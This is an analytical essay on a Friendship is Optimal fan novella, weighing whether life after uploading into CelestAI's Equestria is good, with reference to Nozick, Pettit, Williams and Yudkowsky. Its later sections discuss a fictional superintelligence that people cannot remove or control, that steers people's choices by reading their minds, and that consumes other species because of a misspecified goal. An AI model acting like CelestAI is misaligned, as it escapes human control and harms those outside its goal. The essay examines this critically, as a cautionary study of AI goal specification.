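Lavender could reply that her old life had changed her greatly too. By forty-six, Síofra had lost much of her sense of taste and smell, suffered many small strokes and forgotten most of her childhood, yet nobody thought she had died. Her body had also replaced most of its cells, some several times. Lavender is closer in her sense of smell to the girl on the bicycle than the woman in the chair was.

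This is a good defence of the repairs. If losing half her sense of smell did not end Síofra's life, getting it back should not end it either. The same argument helps defend the missing minutes, and to some extent Human.OS, since puberty alters the brain considerably and nobody consents to that.

The comparison helps less with the copying. Síofra's brain at forty-six had developed from the brain she had at six, and it kept working while its parts changed. Chalmers mentions the puzzle of a ship whose planks are replaced one by one. Most people would say it remains the same ship, but a duplicate built from scratch is a new one. He doubts that this answer carries over neatly to people, whose survival seems to be more than a matter of what we choose to call them. Even so, Síofra's upload is closer to building the duplicate.

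CelestAI could have made uploading more like growing older. It could have replaced Síofra's brain a little at a time while she was awake, then offered her the improvements one by one so that she could turn some down.

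## Whether the paradise is good, and what readers have said

If Lavender is Síofra, or is close enough to her that Síofra had good reason to care what happens to Lavender, then whether emigration was worth it depends on the life Lavender gets. Chatoyance describes in detail a very good first day.

### A day in Canterlot

Lavender wakes in the castle at Canterlot, Equestria's capital, able to smell the fibres of her bed. By the end of dinner she is convinced that she has never really tasted food before. CelestAI tells her that small children experience food in much the same way, and that people lose more than half of their taste buds by the time they grow up. The greatest wonder of her first day is therefore something Síofra had at every meal as a small child, which makes this a modest paradise and a hard one to object to.

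She also has company. She drinks cider, laughs a lot and meets Limeade's boyfriend, a film actor called Rhubarb Grommish. CelestAI tells her she can raise foals if she wants, and hear the hoofsteps of her grandchildren.

The paradise even has small embarrassments. Lavender has been lying across Thunder Steed, who asks to stay behind for a few minutes to stretch his back. She feels guilty, and is surprised that anyone can hurt his back in an ideal world, until Limeade makes her blush in a corridor by explaining that Thunder Steed likes her. CelestAI could have told her this at once, but evidently judged that she would rather find out this way.

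Anyone who calls this life a horror has to account for how pleasant it is, and for the job and colleagues it replaced. Most objections concern what underlies the pleasantness.

### Living with a mind reader

CelestAI constantly monitors every pony's thoughts and knows them before the pony does. At bedtime, Lavender notices that it still asks what is troubling her, though it could presumably tell her "to nine decimal places". She wonders whether asking somehow satisfies values. It probably does, since most people would rather tell a friend about a worry than have the friend announce it to them.

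CelestAI then offers to sing Lavender a lullaby. Part of her is embarrassed and rebels, but she finds herself nodding, because it is what her heart wants. A human friend would have had to take her word for what she wanted. CelestAI can see both wishes and act on the one it considers deeper, and Lavender can't check its judgment. This matters little for a lullaby, but over a few centuries, a woman whose ruler always sides with her heart against her embarrassment might get very little practice at saying no.

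Lavender could not remove CelestAI if she wanted to, and she has no body to return to. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues in *Republicanism* (1997) that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master can interfere whenever he likes. CelestAI fits this argument awkwardly. Pettit objected to power that nothing forces to follow the interests of the people under it, and CelestAI's programming forces it to follow Lavender's values more closely than any constitution binds a king. But in *On the People's Terms* (2012) he put more weight on whether people control the power that interferes with them, and Lavender has no control over CelestAI. She is protected because Hanna, whom she never met, wrote a goal that happens to include her.

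Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who founded LessWrong, raised a related worry in a series of essays on what would make a very long and comfortable future worth living in. In *Free to Optimize* (2009), he argued that people want to direct their own lives, and that a superintelligence that arranged every detail for them would take away that control, even if it did so well. He preferred an AI that improved the background rules and then let people make their own choices.

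CelestAI can answer that it will leave people alone as much as they value being left alone, just as it would presumably drop the pause button for Genjen. But any danger it supplied would be one it had chosen, which is what matters for Yudkowsky's objection.

### Friends made to order

Chatoyance's narrator says that CelestAI made the ponies in the most common shards to fulfil values, and that it fulfils the ponies' values in return. The Eldraeverse post, from April 2016, criticises the creation of such ponies in Iceman's story. It calls it "really horrifying" for an AI to make intelligent beings as instruments for satisfying others, and to do so without first checking whether the values they serve are sane or ethical.

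These are separate complaints, and the one about instruments has a fairly good reply. Human parents also have children partly for their own reasons, and few people think the children are worse off for it if their parents love them and they have lives of their own. Thunder Steed is overjoyed, and Limeade has a job, a sense of humour and a boyfriend. If they are conscious and happy, they gain from Lavender's arrival too, and without emigrants like her they would probably not exist.

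The philosopher Steve Petersen defended a similar view in *The Ethics of Robot Servitude* (2007), arguing that it need not be wrong to build robots that truly want to do our laundry, since doing it would fulfil them. People often object by citing the cow in Douglas Adams's *The Restaurant at the End of the Universe* (1980), which wants diners to eat it and recommends its own shoulder. In a 2020 paper on the design of conscious AI, Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza argue that a being with the moral standing of a human should, unlike the cow, value its own interests as highly as other people's and have the chance to explore and discover its own values.

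Thunder Steed does reasonably well on the first of these, because nobody asks him to sacrifice anything. He does worse on the second. On the first morning Lavender can touch him, he tells her that his world is now complete. He may never have been able to want a different mare or to prefer living alone. People don't choose whom they fall in love with either, but usually nobody with an interest in the outcome chooses for them.

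Created minds may also have less protection than emigrants, since Iceman's consent rules cover only humans. If Chatoyance keeps those rules, CelestAI can do things to created minds without their consent that it can't do to emigrants, even though the two are equals in what they can think and feel.

The complaint about unchecked values is harder to answer. When Lavender asks why anyone would choose to be born again as a foal, CelestAI tells her, "I do not judge, Lavender, I provide." That is a kind thing to say about people with unhappy childhoods, but it would be less comforting about a man who enjoys being feared. The requirement of friendship presumably rules out giving him victims who hate him, and CelestAI wants to satisfy the victims' values as well. But because CelestAI designs the victims, it could give him ponies who like being frightened, and everyone in the shard would be satisfied.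 Whether anything is wrong in that shard depends on whether satisfaction is all that matters, and the Eldraeverse post clearly rejects that view.

Yudkowsky was more concerned about what made-to-order companions do to the people who get them. In his short story *Failed Utopia #4-2* (2009), a badly instructed AI moves men to Mars and women to Venus and gives them partners who suit them better than any human could. The hero, who had a wife, is appalled to find his new companion almost irresistible. Yudkowsky explained his objection in *Interpersonal Entanglement*, an essay published at about the same time. People's lives are complicated partly because other people have not been shaped to fit them, and he thought a future without that complication would be poorer.

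Síofra's case makes the objection look weaker than it is, because she leaves behind colleagues she can't stand and her closest friends are already in the game. Chatoyance's CelestAI also keeps families and friends together in one shard when they value that. The loss would be clearer if only one of them did. If a husband would be a little happier with somebody like Thunder Steed, but his wife wanted him back, CelestAI could satisfy them both by creating someone she liked even better.

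### The experience machine

Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) contains the best-known argument against a life of this sort. Nozick imagines that neuropsychologists have built a machine that can give you any experience you like. You float in a tank with electrodes in your brain and believe that you are writing a great novel or making a friend. Every two years you come out briefly to choose the next two years' experiences. Nozick thought most people would refuse to plug in, and that their refusal shows they care about more than how life feels from the inside.

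He suggested three things they might care about:

- They want to do things, and not merely to have the experience of doing them.
- They want to be a certain kind of person, whereas someone in a tank is neither brave nor kind nor anything else.
- They want contact with a reality deeper than one that people have made up.

Lavender's life meets the first of these quite well. The man in the tank only thinks he has made a friend, but Thunder Steed really is embracing her, and he would really suffer if she were cruel to him. She also knows where she is. David Chalmers draws a similar distinction in *Reality+* (2022), arguing that people in a virtual world can make real choices among real companions, while Nozick's machine plays its users a programme they picked in advance.

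Lavender also has her own particular tastes, even if CelestAI has adjusted her mind. Equestria fails only the demand for a deeper reality, since CelestAI designed everything she will ever see. How much this matters depends on the person. An astronomer might mind terribly that the stars outside the castle window are decoration, but Lavender finds them beautiful, and nothing in the chapter suggests that Síofra was interested in astronomy.

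Nozick then imagined two more machines, one that turns you into whatever person you would like to be and one that brings about whatever results you would like to cause. He concluded that all these machines are disturbing because they live our lives for us. This fits CelestAI better than his earlier image of a person floating in a tank. CelestAI has changed Lavender's instincts, found her a stallion, and dealt with most of her difficulties before she could face them.

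People's refusal to plug in may not prove much either. In a 2010 study, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard told students that they were already in the machine and asked whether they wanted to leave. When told that they were really prisoners in a maximum-security jail, 87 per cent chose to stay, and about half chose to stay even when told that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco. People seem to have some preference for the life they are used to. Síofra's long hesitation and Lavender's embarrassment about it the next day would both fit this preference, which would favour the old life at first and then the new one.

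### Endless life as a pony

Lavender need never wear out, so she could live as long as CelestAI has hardware to run her on. Bernard Williams argued in *The Makropulos Case* (1973) that such a long life would eventually be unbearable. His title comes from a play by Karel Čapek about a woman who took an elixir and has been forty-two for three hundred years. Everything that could happen to a woman of her character has happened to her, and she is bored, cold and ready to die. Williams thought an immortal person faces a dilemma. If her character stays the same, she runs out of things that can interest her. If it changes enough to keep her interested, it is unclear why she should look forward now to the pleasures of the stranger she will become.

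CelestAI has more to offer than the elixir did. If Chatoyance's version keeps Iceman's rules, it can remove Lavender's boredom or her memories when she asks, and it can let her die if death would satisfy her values. Being allowed to die answers the fear of being trapped, provided one trusts CelestAI to judge when she means it. Removing her boredom is less clearly good for her. In *Value Is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky argued that a future that kept every human value except boredom might consist of one excellent experience repeated over and over. He hoped instead that minds could keep growing and so keep finding new things hard enough to be interesting.

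CelestAI does not have the defect he described, because it takes its values from each person, including any hatred of monotony. This is the cleverest part of Hanna's design, because she didn't have to list everything that makes life good and so couldn't leave out boredom. But she did specify friendship and ponies, conditions that most emigrants would never have set. A pianist who loves the feel of the keys under her fingers has a value that hooves can't satisfy. CelestAI can offer her a magical substitute, or wait until she asks to be changed so that she no longer minds.

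Whether life as a pony would be narrow depends partly on what that life includes. In his review *MLP*, Gwern Branwen argues that the cartoon is far more about growing up than its pastel colours suggest. Its characters run businesses, overcome anxieties, learn difficult skills and deal with the occasional plague or bout of mind control, and he thinks its world is a utopia that people would actually want to live in. Lavender's first day has the cider and affection but none of the work. That is fair enough for a first day, but someone who is going to live for thousands of years also needs work and hardship, which CelestAI would have to stage.

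### Those the definition leaves out

By far the most serious charge against the paradise is that, in Iceman's story, Equestria grows by consuming other worlds, along with any inhabitants who fall outside the definition of "human", and this charge applies whether or not Lavender is happy.

Very little can be said in defence of CelestAI's destruction of other species. Lavender doesn't know about it, and her choice doesn't cause it, since CelestAI would expand without her. The Eldraeverse post compares CelestAI with the other AIs that might have come first. It calls Iceman's humans absurdly lucky to have survived in recognisable form and to have their values satisfied at all, given what else people in the story were building. That is fair for humanity, but a species that CelestAI breaks down for parts would fare about as badly under a worse AI.

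The post also calls the story a perfect example of what happens when the builders of a godlike AI make only the tiniest mistake. If so, the mistake was in one definition, and it could end more lives than Equestria ever holds.

### What readers made of it

Most published verdicts on this paradise are about *Friendship is Optimal*. Gwern found that story's readers evenly divided between utopia and dystopia, and gives as a typical reaction that it "would be hell, but it's better than our world today". That reaction is more coherent than it sounds, because a person can think CelestAI is a dreadful thing to have built and still envy Lars.

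In his launch announcement, Iceman thanked everyone on LessWrong who had helped edit the story. These early readers already worried about badly specified AI. One of them, Steven Bukal, called it a really great story but advised Iceman to test it on bronies from outside the forum as well, to find out which ideas needed more explanation. At least one idea evidently did, since according to TV Tropes some people had to be told that the story was cosmic horror and not wish-fulfilment.

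The wiki also lists a fan-made electronic track for Iceman's story, "Heaven is Terrifying", which it describes as eerie yet soothing. The track shares its title with Chatoyance's novella. Yudkowsky had made much the same point in *Eutopia is Scary* (2009), where he argued that a better future would frighten us at first, as our world would frighten a visitor from the eighteenth century. Fear is therefore poor evidence that Equestria is bad, though it isn't evidence that Equestria is good either.

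The first comments on the novella itself date from its opening chapters, before Síofra had emigrated, so they concern CelestAI's manner rather than life in its care. Readers enjoyed being frightened. One found things "a little creepy" already, another wrote that Chatoyance's CelestAI "continues to terrify", and a third was scared without knowing why. Several also wanted what CelestAI offers. One wanted a PonyPad despite having no idea what chaos it would cause, and two others said, in CelestAI's own phrase, that the story had satisfied their values. One reader trusted Chatoyance to see that things turned out all right for her heroine. Another judged from the cover picture that Síofra would come to regret her decision, though on her first night she regrets only having made a fuss.

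In 2023 Iceman withdrew his story as a forecast, arguing that large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, work nothing like CelestAI. They learn about human values from large amounts of text, and they don't have the fixed numerical goal that Yudkowsky's theories had led him to expect. This difference makes Hanna's definitions the most dated part of the setting. An AI that had learned the word "coercion" from ordinary writing would know that it covers what happened to Lars, though it might not care. Chatoyance's novella loses less, because Síofra's difficulty was deciding whether to live inside something with a goal, however it had acquired that goal.
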